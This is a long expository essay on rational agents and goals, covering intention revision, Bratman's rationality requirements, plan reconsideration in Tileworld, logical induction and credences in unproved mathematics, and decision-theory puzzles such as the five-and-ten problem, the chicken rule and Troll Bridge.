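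A working robot has several deliveries to make, and a problem with one can affect the others. In 2009, the computer scientist Yoav Shoham proposed treating intentions as entries in a database, stored alongside the agent's beliefs. *Intention as Commitment toward Time* (van Zee, Doder and colleagues, 2020) builds on this idea. In its logic, each intended action has preconditions, which are assumptions about what must be true for the agent to perform it. The agent's beliefs and intentions are coherent as long as it could perform its intended actions with their preconditions met.

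Suppose the robot intends to hand over the parcel in Room 214 at 10:00 and to collect a trolley from the basement at 10:05. The handover has the precondition that Room 214 exists. When the robot learns that it doesn't, it has to drop that intention, but it can still fetch the trolley. If Room 214 did exist but the lift to the basement took ten minutes, the robot could do either errand on time but not both, so it would have to drop one or reschedule it. Rescheduling is usually better, since it gives up neither goal.

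Logics of this kind borrow the methods of AGM, but they have to keep an agent's intentions from distorting its beliefs. A robot that intends to deliver a parcel at 10:00 may reasonably expect the parcel to be there at 10:05 and plan accordingly. One solution is to keep two sets of beliefs: "strong" beliefs, which don't depend on what the robot intends, and "weak" beliefs, which follow from its strong beliefs and intentions together. If the robot learns that there is no Room 214, a strong belief changes, which can make it drop an intention. Dropping an intention can change only weak beliefs, so a robot that cancels the delivery stops expecting the parcel to arrive but doesn't conclude that the room is missing.

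This makes the difference between goals and beliefs precise, because evidence about the world can change what the agent intends, but its intentions can't change what it believes independently of them. The blind robot satisfied the compatibility conditions but reversed this relationship, since its intention determined what it could believe about the room.

Grant, Kraus and colleagues (2010) noted in *Postulates for revising BDI structures* that researchers had done a great deal on revising beliefs but very little on revising desires and intentions. They proposed postulates for all three. When two errands clash, the designers still have to set the priorities, as they did for the robot's beliefs.

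### Can anyone intend the impossible?

Rao and Georgeff's logic includes the assumption that nobody intends what they believe is impossible. Philosophers disagree about whether this is true. Aristotle thought that people can wish for impossible things but can't choose them. He thought people can also wish for things they have no power over, such as a particular athlete winning a contest, but can choose only what they think they can bring about themselves. On this view, the robot at the missing door may wish that the parcel were in Room 214, but it can't choose to put it there.

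Bratman makes the weaker claim that a rational person's intentions must be consistent with each other and with their beliefs, so that all their plans could succeed together if those beliefs were true. The lecture notes *Belief, Intention, Intentional Action, and the Simple View* point out that people can still have intentions that break this requirement, though they can be criticised for it. Bratman also rejects the stronger requirement that people believe they will do what they intend. Someone who knows he is absent-minded can intend to stop at the shop on his way home without believing that he will.

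His best-known example comes from Bratman, in *Two Faces of Intention*. An ambidextrous man plays two video games at once, trying to guide a missile into a target in each. Hitting either target ends both games, and if he is about to hit both at the same moment, they shut down before he hits anything. He knows this, so he knows he can't hit both. Playing both can still be sensible. If he has a 30% chance of hitting the target when he plays one game, and a 20% chance of hitting each target when he plays both, then playing both gives him a 40% chance of hitting one.

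Suppose the player hits the left target. He was trying to and it took skill, so he hit it intentionally. If that means he intended to hit it, he must also have intended to hit the right one, because he was treating both the same way. His intentions would then be inconsistent with his beliefs, and he would be irrational, but he doesn't seem to be. Bratman concludes that the player intended to hit neither target. He was only trying to hit each of them, and people can do something intentionally without intending exactly that.

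Others accept the intentions and drop the requirement. The philosopher Hugh McCann argued that the player does intend to hit each target. The player's aim at the left target guides his left hand and makes him correct his mistakes, as an intention would, and calling it an attempt doesn't change what it does. In 1992 Kirk Ludwig went further and attacked as dogma the idea that someone who intends to do something must believe there is at least some chance of success. Suppose a driver is certain her battery is dead, but her passenger insists that she start the car. She turns the key and the engine starts. She seems to have started it intentionally, though a defender of Bratman can reply that she intended only to turn the key and prove her point.

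Ludwig's claim needs stronger support than McCann's because Ludwig's driver believes she can't start the car at all, while McCann's player believes he can hit either target but not both. The driver turns the key only because she has a further aim that doesn't depend on the car starting. Without such an aim, it is hard to see why she would try.

The robot is in the same position as the player if it calls both lifts, knowing that it can ride only one. A program that deletes any goal inconsistent with the others would cancel one of the calls, and the robot would wait longer on average. Designers can avoid this by applying the consistency check only to plans that other plans depend on. The robot may then try for both lifts, but it shouldn't schedule one delivery assuming it will take the left lift and another assuming it will take the right.

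### How often to reconsider

An agent with a rule for dropping impossible goals may misjudge a difficulty and give up a goal it could have achieved. It may also spend so long checking whether its plan is still worthwhile that it achieves nothing. In the early 1990s, David Kinny and Michael Georgeff studied how checking affects an agent's effectiveness, using a simplified version of a simulation called Tileworld. Their agent moves around a grid with obstacles and scores points by reaching holes, which appear and disappear. They measured effectiveness as the share of available points the agent scored, and varied how fast the world changed and how long planning took.

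Experiments in Tileworld compared bold agents, which carry out a whole plan before reconsidering it, with cautious agents, which reconsider at every opportunity. Bold agents did better when the world changed slowly, because the cautious ones spent time confirming plans that were still good. When the world changed quickly, the bold agents kept walking towards holes that had disappeared and ignored new ones nearby, so the cautious agents did better. Tileworld's designers later repeated and extended these experiments, and found that the value of sticking to a plan depended significantly on the environment.

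A small calculation with invented numbers shows why. Each delivery takes the parcel robot 10 minutes, and checking whether the delivery is still possible takes one minute. A cautious robot that checks after every minute of travel needs 20 minutes for each successful trip. On a quiet day, every trip can succeed. On a busy day, four trips in five become hopeless in the first minute because the recipient has left. A third robot makes no checks but gets a radio message as soon as a trip becomes hopeless. The table gives the average number of successful deliveries in two hours.

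| Robot | Quiet day | Busy day |
|---|---|---|
| Bold | 12 | 2.4 |
| Cautious | 6 | 4.3 |
| Bold, with a radio | 12 | 8.6 |

The cautious robot does better than the bold one when more than five in nine trips are hopeless. The robot with the radio drops every impossible goal immediately, yet it never does worse than either. The bold robot loses time because it doesn't know when a trip has become hopeless, and the cautious robot loses time checking. Neither loss is evidence against a rule that an agent drops a goal once it believes the goal is impossible. That rule is also quite strict, since it doesn't let the robot quit because a delivery has become tedious or a more attractive one has turned up.

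Some evidence suggests that people benefit from being strict in this way. In *The adaptive value of stubborn goals*, Holton, Niv and O'Reilly review people's tendency to persist with a chosen goal, which often looks irrational. They suggest that persistence saves mental effort, protects decisions from interference, and keeps people motivated when rewards are far off. A robot has no obvious need for help with motivation, but it does have limited computing time and many distractions.

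The objection does succeed against an agent that wrongly believes its goal is impossible. Room 214 may be behind a fire door, and the single-minded robot would then give up a delivery it could have made, even though it followed its rule correctly. Reconsidering more often wouldn't necessarily help, because the robot would rely on the same mistaken beliefs each time. Requiring better evidence before the robot accepts that a goal is impossible would help, especially if the goal is important and checking again takes little effort.

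## An agent that does not yet know whether its goal is possible

A robot that drops impossible goals has to know which goals are impossible, and sometimes nobody knows. For more than two thousand years, mathematicians tried to square the circle, which means constructing a square with exactly the same area as a given circle in a finite number of steps, using only a compass and an unmarked straightedge. In 1882 Ferdinand von Lindemann proved that this is impossible.

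A circle of radius 1 has an area of π, so the square needs sides of length √π. A compass and straightedge can produce only lengths that come from whole numbers by adding, subtracting, multiplying, dividing and taking square roots. All such lengths are algebraic, meaning they solve some polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients. If √π were algebraic, π would be too, but Lindemann proved that π isn't algebraic.

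Suppose someone in 1700 had told an artificial agent to square the circle. The goal was already contradictory, but the agent had no way to see this. It faced logical uncertainty, which is doubt about a statement that logic or mathematics already settles but that the agent hasn't worked out. In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) compare this with ordinary uncertainty by imagining a computer whose program we know. We may be unsure of its output because the input depended on a coin toss we didn't see, or because the program calculates whether the 87,653rd digit of π is odd or even and we haven't had time to do the same. We could work out the digit just by thinking, without the observation we'd need to learn how the coin landed.

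### Why ordinary probability theory gives the goal no chance

The standard treatment of credences assigns 0 to any statement that is true in no possibility. The agent's credence in "a construction that squares the circle exists" must therefore be 0, even in 1700, before the 1882 proof that no such construction exists. Every action then gets the same score, as it did for the navigation app at 8:56.

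The same result follows from the rule that if A implies B, an agent must be at least as confident of B as of A. Every mathematical truth follows from 1 + 1 = 2, in the sense that it can't be false while 1 + 1 = 2 is true. The agent must therefore be as sure of Lindemann's theorem as it is of 1 + 1 = 2. An agent that met this requirement would rightly give up immediately, but no real agent could meet it without first proving the theorem.

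The usual argument for the requirement is about betting. If the agent has a credence of 0.30 that a construction exists, it will pay $30 for a ticket that pays $100 if one does. No such construction exists, so the agent is certain to lose, but in 1700 no bookmaker knew that. Garrabrant and colleagues credit the philosopher Ellery Eells with the point that a bookmaker can always beat an agent this way by knowing one logical fact that the agent doesn't. Losing such a bet seems to show ignorance rather than irrationality.

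In 1967 the philosopher Ian Hacking proposed a weaker requirement, under which a person has to be certain of a logical truth only once she knows that it is one. In 1700, then, the agent may have a credence of 0.30, which it drops to 0 when it learns of Lindemann's proof. In 2004 Haim Gaifman developed a related idea for agents with limited deductive ability. Roughly, the agent has credences in a limited set of sentences, and those credences have to respect only the logical connections it can derive within that set. Robbie Williams has proposed replacing logically possible worlds with the worlds that the person treats as possible. For anyone who hasn't seen Lindemann's proof, these can include worlds where a construction exists.

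These proposals allow a credence of 0.30, but they also allow 0.95 or 0.0001, and some credences in unproved statements are clearly better than others. For example, near a large number N, about 1 in ln N integers is prime, so a mathematician who sees a random hundred-digit number can assign a probability of about 1/230 that it is prime before trying any divisions.

Mathematicians had evidence about the circle too. In the 1760s Johann Lambert proved that π is irrational. This didn't settle the question, since √2 is also irrational but easy to construct, but it ruled out the simplest ways of succeeding. In 1837 Pierre Wantzel proved that two other Greek problems, doubling the cube and trisecting an arbitrary angle, are impossible with the same tools. A sensible agent would have become more pessimistic each time, though it is hard to say by how much. In *Plausibility and probability in deductive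 reasoning*, MacFie (2017) models fair bets on unproved statements and comments that some subjectivity would remain if mathematicians accepted "semi-rigorous" proofs, which leave a little doubt.

### Credences as market prices

Garrabrant and colleagues don't try to calculate the right credence for each statement. They describe a test for a whole series of credences that an agent revises day by day. It has four parts:

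1. **A growing list of proved statements.** A program adds a finite number of statements each day and never removes any. For example, the list on day n might contain every theorem of Peano arithmetic (the standard axioms for whole numbers) that has a proof of at most n characters.
2. **Prices.** A share in a statement is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. Each day the agent sets a price for every statement, at which it has to buy or sell. The price is its credence, so 30 cents means 0.30.
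3. **Traders.** A trader is a program that looks at the prices so far and places orders. It must be efficient, which means that the time it needs on day n can grow like n² or n³, for instance, but not like 2ⁿ.
4. **The criterion.** No efficient trader may exploit the market by making unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. Prices that meet this criterion form a logical inductor.

Traders often hold shares in statements that nobody has proved or refuted, so the definition needs a way to value them. It uses every assignment of "true" and "false" that obeys the basic rules for "and", "or" and "not" and makes everything on the list true. The authors call such assignments worlds. If Tᵢ is what the trader buys and sells on day i, including the cash, and Dₙ is the list on day n, the possible values of its holdings are

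{ W(T₁ + … + Tₙ) : n = 1, 2, 3, …, and W makes every statement in Dₙ true }

The trader exploits the market if these values have a lower limit but no upper limit.

Suppose the list contains "if a construction exists, π is algebraic", which mathematicians knew well before 1882. The agent prices "a construction exists" at 30 cents and "π is algebraic" at 20 cents. A trader sells one share of the first, buys one share of the second and keeps the 10 cent difference. The two shares cancel out if both statements are true, and neither pays anything if both are false. If π is algebraic but no construction exists, the trader gets another dollar. The trader can't lose, and if the agent never corrects its prices, the trader can repeat the trade every day without limit. The agent therefore eventually has to price "π is algebraic" at least as high as "a construction exists", which it can do without knowing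 whether either statement is true.

The definition also requires a trader's orders to change gradually as prices change. Without this requirement, a trader could make money at any price on the statement "this statement is true if and only if its price today is below 50 cents". It would buy below 50 cents and sell at 50 cents or more. If the trader has to move gradually from buying to selling, there is a price in between at which it does neither.

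The main proof uses the same idea. For any trader, one can calculate prices at which it makes no trades. Garrabrant and colleagues combine the traders into a single "supertrader", include more of them each day, and set the prices accordingly. This proves that a program can meet the criterion for any such list.

### What the criterion guarantees

The price of every statement approaches a limit, which is 1 if the theory behind the list proves the statement and 0 if the theory refutes it. In a theory that can prove Lindemann's theorem, the price of "a construction exists" therefore approaches 0. This alone isn't much of an achievement, because a program could do the same by pricing everything at 0 and changing a price to 1 when a proof appears.

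A stronger result concerns long sequences of statements. Suppose that on day n somebody asks the agent to construct a regular polygon with 7 × 2ⁿ sides, starting with 14, then 28, then 56. All these tasks are impossible with compass and straightedge. The agent's credence that each task is possible, on the day it receives it, tends to 0, even if the list doesn't contain the disproof until years later. If the prices kept rising above 5 cents, a trader could keep making money by selling a share each time and waiting for the disproof. For sequences of provable statements, the credence tends to 1. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this with the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who could come to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after checking enough of the earlier ones.

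The sequence has to be easy to write down, though its members may be very hard to prove. The result also sets no deadline by which the price of any single statement has to be low. An agent that keeps being given impossible construction tasks will eventually recognise them as impossible when they arrive, but the theorem doesn't help much if the agent's only task is to square the circle.

An agent can also find patterns in statements without knowing which ones are true. If no efficient method predicts the distant digits of π, its credence that the nth digit is a 7 will approach 10%. If it gets statements in groups of seven, and exactly three in each group are true, its credences for each group will eventually add up to about 3.

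If the theory can neither prove nor refute a statement, the statement's price tends to a limit strictly between 0 and 1. To see why the price can't tend to 0, imagine a trader with one dollar. It spends 50 cents on a share when the price falls below 50 cents, 25 cents on another when the price falls below 25 cents, and so on. If the price tended to 0, the trader would collect infinitely many shares for a dollar. The theory would never refute the statement, so each share might still be worth a dollar, and the possible profit would be unlimited. The lowest value at which the price can settle is higher for simpler statements.

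This matters when an agent's goal is impossible but the theory can't prove it. Suppose the agent is waiting for a program to stop, and the program will run forever. The agent's credence that the program will ever stop doesn't tend to 0, but its credence that the program will stop within a given number of steps does, even if that number grows every day as fast as any formula the agent can compute. An agent that can wait only a limited time can therefore give up without ever becoming certain that its goal is impossible.

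A similar result holds for inconsistent theories. If the agent receives an efficiently generated series of sets of axioms, all of them inconsistent, its credence that the latest set is inconsistent will tend to 1, however long the shortest derivation of a contradiction is. An agent that has received a run of contradictory specifications from the same source could therefore distrust the next one before finding anything wrong with it. The agent will also come to expect that a consistent theory, including the one behind its own list, will produce no contradiction within any length it can compute. Löb's theorem doesn't prevent this confidence, because the theorem limits what a theory can prove about its own proofs, and the agent's confidence comes from experience.

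### When the list itself contains a contradiction

All these results assume the theory behind the list is consistent. Suppose a faulty proof adds "π is algebraic" to the list on day 40, and Lindemann's theorem adds its negation on day 50. No assignment can make both true, so from day 50 there are no worlds left in which to value a trader's holdings, and so the set in the definition contains only values from the first 49 days. Each trader has traded a finite number of shares by then, so these values have an upper limit.

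No trader can therefore exploit the market, so every series of prices passes the test, including one that prices 1 + 1 = 2 at three cents from day 50 onwards. This resembles explosion, except that the contradiction makes every credence acceptable instead of every statement provable. Since the criterion no longer restricts the agent's beliefs, what the agent does depends on the details of its program. Removing one of the two statements would repair the list, as in belief revision, but the definition only lets the list grow.

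Adding "no construction exists" to the list does no such damage, because the list is still consistent.

### Guarantees without a date

Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". It wastes computing power and doesn't choose which questions to work on. Its guarantees hold only in the limit, or come with poor bounds on how long they take to apply.

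In one of the paper's examples, every price in a logical inductor is set to 0 on day 23. The result is still a logical inductor, because a limited number of bad days can't give a trader unlimited profits. So although the price of an undecided statement can't tend to 0, it may well be 0 today. The paper's algorithm routinely gives such prices, because on any day it sets prices for a finite number of statements and gives all the others 0. An agent that looked up its credence in its goal too early would find 0 and might give up, although it had no evidence against the goal. It could recover if it looked again later, since these prices, unlike credences under conditionalisation, can rise from 0.

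Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026), in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, prove that no program can compute credences that assign 1 to every theorem of Peano arithmetic and also add up correctly for statements that exclude each other. A program can at best produce a series of estimates that converge to such credences, and no one ever knows how close an estimate is, or even whether it is too high or too low. Statisticians also rely on results about the limit, but they usually know how fast their estimates improve. Mercier and colleagues conclude that without such knowledge, these credences are useless in practice.

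The proof doesn't apply to a logical inductor's daily prices, because they don't have to be consistent with each other. But the limits of those prices do have to be consistent, so the criticism applies to an agent that wants to know how far today's price is from its final value. Mercier and colleagues suggest a weaker requirement, under which an agent that has learned both A and that A implies B must be certain of B. They leave open how to build a computable set of credences that improves as the agent learns more logic.

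Logical induction also gives up a natural requirement that Gaifman proposed in 1964, that credence in a general claim should approach 1 as the agent checks all the cases. For example, an agent that keeps trying to square the circle and failing should presumably become more and more certain that no construction works. But no program can meet Gaifman's requirement and also have credences that are consistent in the limit. *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic* (2012) constructs credences that meet a long list of such requirements, but Garrabrant and colleagues report a proof that no program can even approximate them. The circle-squaring agent can still approach certainty because a proof of impossibility exists, but an agent whose goal is impossible and can't be proved so will always give success some probability.

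### When to stop working

Suppose that squaring the circle pays 100, a day's work costs 1, and the agent has a 10% chance of succeeding each day if the goal is possible. If its credence that the goal is possible is c, a day's work is worth

c × 0.10 × 100 − 1 = 10c − 1

At a credence of 0.30, working is worth 2, so the agent works. At 0.02, working is worth −0.8, so the agent rests, which is worth 0. Working and resting are worth the same at 0.10, and below that the agent stops working.

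Each failure is also evidence that the goal is impossible. The agent has a 90% chance of failing each day if the goal is possible and a 100% chance if it is impossible, so each failed day multiplies the odds that the goal is possible by 0.9.

| Failed days | Credence that the goal is possible | Value of the next day's work |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.300 | 2.00 |
| 5 | 0.202 | 1.02 |
| 10 | 0.130 | 0.30 |
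| 12 | 0.108 | 0.08 |
| 13 | 0.098 | −0.02 |

The agent stops after 13 failed days, although it has not proved the goal impossible and still thinks there is almost a 10% chance that it is possible. This policy is sensible, but if the goal is possible, the agent has about a 25% chance of failing on all 13 days and giving up too soon.

An agent that acted only on finished proofs would have kept working until somebody proved the task impossible. *Math for AI safety* (2026) draws a similar contrast for programs that decide whether to cooperate. A proof search with a fixed limit either finds a proof or finds nothing, whereas a logical inductor's confidence can change while the search continues.

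If a day's work subtracts nothing from the score, the agent's usual method is worth 10c a day, a worse method with a 5% daily chance is worth 5c, and resting is worth 0. When the credence c is 0.30, these values are 3, 1.5 and 0. When it is 0.02, they are 0.2, 0.1 and 0. The scores shrink in the same proportion, so their order doesn't change and the agent keeps using its usual method. It will do so even at a credence of one in a billion, and no number of failures will bring its credence to 0. A logical inductor wouldn't necessarily help, because its price for an impossible goal may tend to 0 without reaching it.

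If the agent's credence were exactly 0, its options would tie. An agent that loses nothing by spending time therefore behaves very differently depending on whether it is certain or almost certain that its goal is impossible. If spending time has even a small downside, or the agent has some other useful task, the difference disappears because the agent stops in either case.

But a large enough reward can outweigh the cost. The agent stops when its credence falls below the daily cost divided by the product of the daily chance and the reward. With a reward of 100, that threshold is 1/(0.10 × 100), or 0.10. With a reward of a million, it is 0.00001, and a day's work at a credence of 0.02 is worth 1,999. The agent would then need extremely strong evidence before giving up.

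The agent needs a basis for the 10% figure. *On AI and Progress in Mathematics* (2026) treats mathematical reasoning as a search with a budget and a probability of success. It notes that researchers already score theorem-proving programs by the share of test problems they solve within a fixed number of attempts. An agent could estimate its chances from its own record on similar problems that turned out to be solvable.

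For the circle, though, the 10% is the chance of doing something impossible, assuming it is possible. Ordinary probability theory can't define this number, because it would have to divide by 0. In logical induction, the agent divides its credence in "the goal is possible and I succeed today" by its credence in "the goal is possible", which works unless the second credence is 0. In that case, Garrabrant and colleagues set the result to 1, which would make both success and failure certain. This does no harm here, because the agent multiplies the result by its credence of 0. Garrabrant and colleagues think a good reasoner should give sensible answers about impossible assumptions, but it is unclear whether their algorithm does.

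Logical induction also doesn't choose actions. A later model, the Boundedly Rational Inductive Agent, does this by giving each decision to the trader that bids the most for it. A trader that kept paying for the chance to square the circle would presumably run out of money and lose its influence over the agent. *Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond* (2025) cites both this model and logical induction as evidence that markets are useful for modeling agents with limited computing power.

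### If the proof is wrong

A published proof of impossibility gives the agent strong evidence, but mathematicians sometimes accept proofs that contain mistakes. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring countries share a colour. In 1890 Percy Heawood found an error in it. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the theorem in 1976 with the help of a computer.

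Suppose that in 1879 an agent is trying to draw a map that needs five colours, with a credence of 0.30 that one exists and the same rewards and costs as before. If mathematicians are 21 times as likely to accept a proof of impossibility when the task really is impossible, Kempe's paper reduces the odds from 3:7 to 3:147. The agent's credence drops to 0.02, and it stops. When Heawood finds the mistake, the paper no longer counts as evidence, so the agent's credence returns to about 0.30 and it starts work again. No such map exists, but the agent responds reasonably to the evidence both times.

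If the agent had treated Kempe's proof as certain, its credence that its goal was possible would have dropped to 0, and conditionalising on Heawood's discovery couldn't have raised it again. Designers therefore have a good reason to keep that credence slightly above 0. But an agent with even a small credence would work forever if there were no penalty for spending time, so they also need to penalise the time it spends. Rounding small credences down to 0 would also stop the agent, but the agent might then ignore news that the proof was wrong.

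A logical inductor can't allow for errors in the statements on its list, because the definition counts only the worlds where all of them are true. Designers could add "a journal has accepted a proof that four colours are enough" to the list instead of the theorem itself. The list would then remain consistent if the proof turned out to be wrong, and the agent could learn from experience how often such proofs fail. Theorems with machine-checked proofs are much safer to add directly, though someone still has to check that the formal statement matches the agent's goal. Lindemann's proof, for example, rules out squaring the circle only with compass and straightedge. The ancient Greeks could do it with a curve called the quadratrix, so an agent that can use other tools shouldn't give up because of his proof.

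## Agents that derive contradictions about their own actions

An agent that tries to square the circle can leave itself out of its calculations, because no fact about π depends on what it decides. But if an agent has copies elsewhere in the world, or deals with someone who can read its code, its decisions are connected to what others do, so it has a reason to study its own code. It may then be able to prove what it will choose before it has chosen, which can make it choose badly even if its goal is consistent and easy to achieve.

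The standard example is the five-and-ten problem, in which an agent can take either a $5 note or a $10 note and wants as much money as possible. A navigation app could easily solve this by putting each option into its world model, which doesn't include the app itself, and comparing the results. But *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of problems for agents that are part of the world they reason about, describes a program that takes the $5.

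### A proof that makes itself true

Let A be the agent's choice and U the money it gets. The universe is a two-line program in which U is 10 if A is 10, and 5 if A is 5. The agent knows this program and its own, which works as follows:

1. Spend a long time searching for a proof of a statement of the form "if A = 5 then U = x, and if A = 10 then U = y", where x and y can each be 0, 5 or 10.
2. If the search finds such a proof with x greater than y, take the $5.
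3. Otherwise, take the $10.

This is less safe than it looks. The $5 pays 5 and the $10 pays 10, but an "if" statement in classical logic is true whenever its first half is false. If the agent takes the $5, then "A = 10" is false, so "if A = 10 then U = 0" is true.

Let P be the statement "if A = 5 then U = 5, and if A = 10 then U = 0". The agent can reason about P like this:

1. Suppose P has a proof that the search can reach.
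2. The agent will then find a proof with x greater than y, so it will take the $5.
3. The universe will pay 5, which makes the first half of P true.
4. "A = 10" will be false, which makes the second half true.
5. So if P is provable, P is true.

The agent hasn't yet proved P, only that P would be true if it were provable. It gets the rest from a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Löb's theorem applies to theories such as Peano arithmetic. If the theory can prove "if P is provable, then P", it can also prove P. With □ for "it is provable that", this is

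□(□P → P) → □P

So P is provable. Given enough time, the agent finds a proof and takes the $5, which makes P true.

Löb's theorem shows that a theory can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" only for statements P that it can prove anyway. This is surprising, because one might expect a theory to be able to prove this for any statement. The proof uses a self-referring sentence L, defined as "if L is provable, then P". Suppose L is provable. The theory can then also prove that L is provable, since checking a proof is routine, so it can prove P. We are assuming the theory has shown that if P is provable, then P is true, so P is true. This argument establishes "if L is provable, then P", which is L itself. L is therefore provable, and P follows.

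If P is a false statement such as 0 = 1, then "if P is provable, then P" means that the theory is consistent. By Löb's theorem, a theory that proves its own consistency also proves 0 = 1. This is Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

The agent that takes the $5 can prove both "if I take the $10, I get $10" and "if I take the $10, I get nothing". These statements are consistent because both are true of an agent that doesn't take the $10. Only under the assumption that it does take the $10 do they lead to a contradiction, from which anything can be proved. The agent's beliefs are all true and its goal makes sense. Its mistake is to treat the second statement, which is true only because it won't take the $10, as information about what it would get if it did. *Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem* reduces the agent's rule to "if I can prove I will take the $5, I take it", which is a bad rule.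 Thinking for longer doesn't help, because the proof is valid.

People can make equally absurd predictions without harm. Someone who knows she will take the $10 might say that she'd have to be blind to take the $5. Her prediction makes the $5 look bad, so she still chooses correctly, whereas the agent makes its absurd prediction about the better option. *Embedded Agency* uses the agent's mistake to show that nobody has a precise account of what it means to consider an option, even when the choice is this easy. It doesn't claim that future machines are likely to make this mistake.

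The program above slightly favours the $5, since it takes the $5 when it finds a proof and the $10 by default. A fairer program would look for any proof of what both options pay, starting with the shortest, and take the option that pays more. This normally works because the universe's code is so simple, but it can fail if the universe calculates the $10 payment in a long and complicated way. A genuine proof has to follow that calculation, which never runs if the agent takes the $5. A spurious proof can therefore skip it, so it can be shorter and the program can find it first.

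*An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*, a post from 2012, describes an agent that gets its proofs from a separate program. (UDT is updateless decision theory, which recommends the policy that would have seemed best before the agent observed anything.) The agent checks every proof, but a malicious program can still make it take the worse option by sending it a valid proof. Designers might also build a program that does this by accident, for example by having it look first at the actions likely to have short proofs. If the long calculation ended in a payment of 0, the agent might take the $5 because of a spurious proof and happen to be right.

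### Doing whatever you can prove you won't do

In 2011 Vladimir Nesov proposed a remedy that people now call the chicken rule, or "playing chicken with the universe". Vladimir Slepnev used it in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, where the agent works roughly as follows:

1. If there is a proof that the agent won't take some action, take that action at once.
2. Otherwise, find a provable payoff for each action. If an action has none, "break down and cry because the universe is unfair".
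3. Take the action with the highest payoff.

Step 1 helps by ruling out a proof that taking the $10 pays nothing. Suppose such a proof existed. The universe's code also gives a proof that taking the $10 pays $10. The agent can't get both amounts, so together these would prove that it doesn't take the $10. Step 1 would then make it take the $10, and the theory would have proved something false. If the theory proves only true statements, the bad proof therefore can't exist, and the agent finds the correct payoffs and takes the $10.

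The breakdown in step 2 is a joke, but a program does need an instruction for this case, as the navigation app did for a missing map entry. Nobody could build the model, because it relies on an oracle that always correctly answers whether a statement is provable, and no computer program can do this. Slepnev used the oracle because an agent with a limited search depends on an arbitrary choice of limit.

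Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with known search order*, finds the chicken rule unsatisfying because the agent deliberately sabotages its self-knowledge. The rule is hard to extend to credences, and it is unclear whether an agent that could edit its own code would keep it. The rule could also make verification harder. Engineers might want to prove that a delivery robot will never drive down the stairs. If the robot follows the rule and driving down the stairs is one of its options, its own theory cannot prove this, provided the theory proves only true statements. If a mistaken axiom made the proof possible, the robot would drive down the stairs.

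However, Benson-Tilsen also shows that something like the rule is hard to avoid. He considers agents that check the possible payoffs of each action in a fixed order that they know. Suppose the first payoff such an agent checks is 5 for the $5 and 0 for the $10. If it could prove that it won't take the $10, every claim about what it would get by taking the $10 would be provable. It would then accept the first payoff it checks, 0, and take the $5. So if the agent can prove that it won't take the $10, it won't take it, and by Löb's theorem it can prove this.

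An agent that first checks whether taking the $10 pays 10 avoids this. If it could prove that it won't take the $10, it would value the $10 at 10 and take it, so Löb's theorem can't be used to prove that it won't. Checking the best possible payoff first for every action has the same effect as the chicken rule. Benson-Tilsen proves that, for these agents, this is the only search order that guarantees the best choice whatever the actions pay.

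### The troll under the bridge

The chicken rule can lead to a different bad proof. In *Troll Bridge*, the researcher Abram Demski describes an agent that can cross a bridge, which is worth 10, or stay where it is, which is worth 0. A troll under the bridge blows it up if the agent crosses for a dumb reason, which in the basic version means crossing when the agent's logic is inconsistent. The explosion is worth −10. Demski credits all of the results to Sam Eisenstat.

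The agent reasons in Peano arithmetic (PA). In a slightly simplified version, it crosses if PA proves "if I cross, I get 10", and otherwise stays. It doesn't need a separate chicken rule, because if PA proved that the agent won't cross, PA would also prove "if I cross, I get 10", and the agent would cross.

Let X be "if I cross, I get −10".

1. Suppose PA proves X.
2. Suppose also that the agent crosses.
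3. The agent crosses only if PA proves "if I cross, I get 10", so PA proves that as well.
4. The agent can't get both 10 and −10, so PA proves that it doesn't cross.
5. PA can also check the proof from line 3 against the agent's code, so it proves that the agent does cross. PA is therefore inconsistent.
6. The troll blows up the bridge, and the agent gets −10.
7. Lines 2 to 6 show that if the agent crosses, it gets −10, which is X. So if PA proves X, X is true.
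8. By Löb's theorem, PA proves X.

If PA is consistent, it can't also prove that crossing yields 10, so the agent stays. Demski's presentation starts with line 2 and applies Löb's theorem while still assuming that the agent crosses. A commenter pointed out that this step isn't valid in general, but the proof doesn't need it if the assumptions come in the order above.

Nearly all mathematicians believe PA is consistent. If they are right, a program that simply crossed without thinking would get 10.

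### Is it a mistake to stay?

The agent can't prove that the bridge is safe, because that would mean proving its own logic consistent. Demski accepts that the agent has to stay if it crosses only when it has such a proof, but he objects to its reason for staying. It is certain that the bridge would explode if it crossed, when it should arguably be unsure. It also reasons as if crossing the bridge could make arithmetic inconsistent.

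One commenter thought the agent's reasoning was sane, because if the agent crosses, it must have proved that crossing is a good idea, and therefore that its logic is consistent. Only an inconsistent logic can prove its own consistency, so the bridge will explode.

Demski replied with an example from chess. A player sees that she can force checkmate in four moves by putting her queen in danger. But she thinks only poor players put their queens in danger, and a poor player would bungle the next four moves, so she rejects the winning move. The commenter answered that if a player's skill varies from day to day, a dumb-looking move is evidence about how she will play next. Demski conceded this for cases where she has some other reason to think the move is dumb. But he still thought it crazy to call a move dumb only because of the mistakes that would follow, while expecting those mistakes only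 because the move is dumb.

By that standard, the agent in the basic version may be reasonable, because it has a separate reason not to cross, namely that it can't prove the bridge safe. Demski therefore puts more weight on a version where the agent can take a calculated risk. This agent uses credences and has three rules:

- If its credence that it will cross is 0, it crosses.
- If its credence that it will stay is 0, it stays.
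- Otherwise it takes the action with the higher expected utility, and stays if they tie.

The first two rules are a chicken rule for credences. The troll now blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of the first rule. If the agent thought crossing had a 1% chance of making the troll blow up the bridge, crossing would be worth 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 10 = 9.8, so it should cross.

The agent stays anyway. Suppose "if I cross, I get −10" is provable. The agent is certain of everything provable, so it scores crossing at −10 and staying at 0. It could then cross only because of the first rule, and the troll would blow up the bridge. So if the statement is provable, it is true, and Löb's theorem again makes it provable. The agent never weighs the risk. It would give up the 10 points for crossing safely even if the explosion took away only a millionth of a point.

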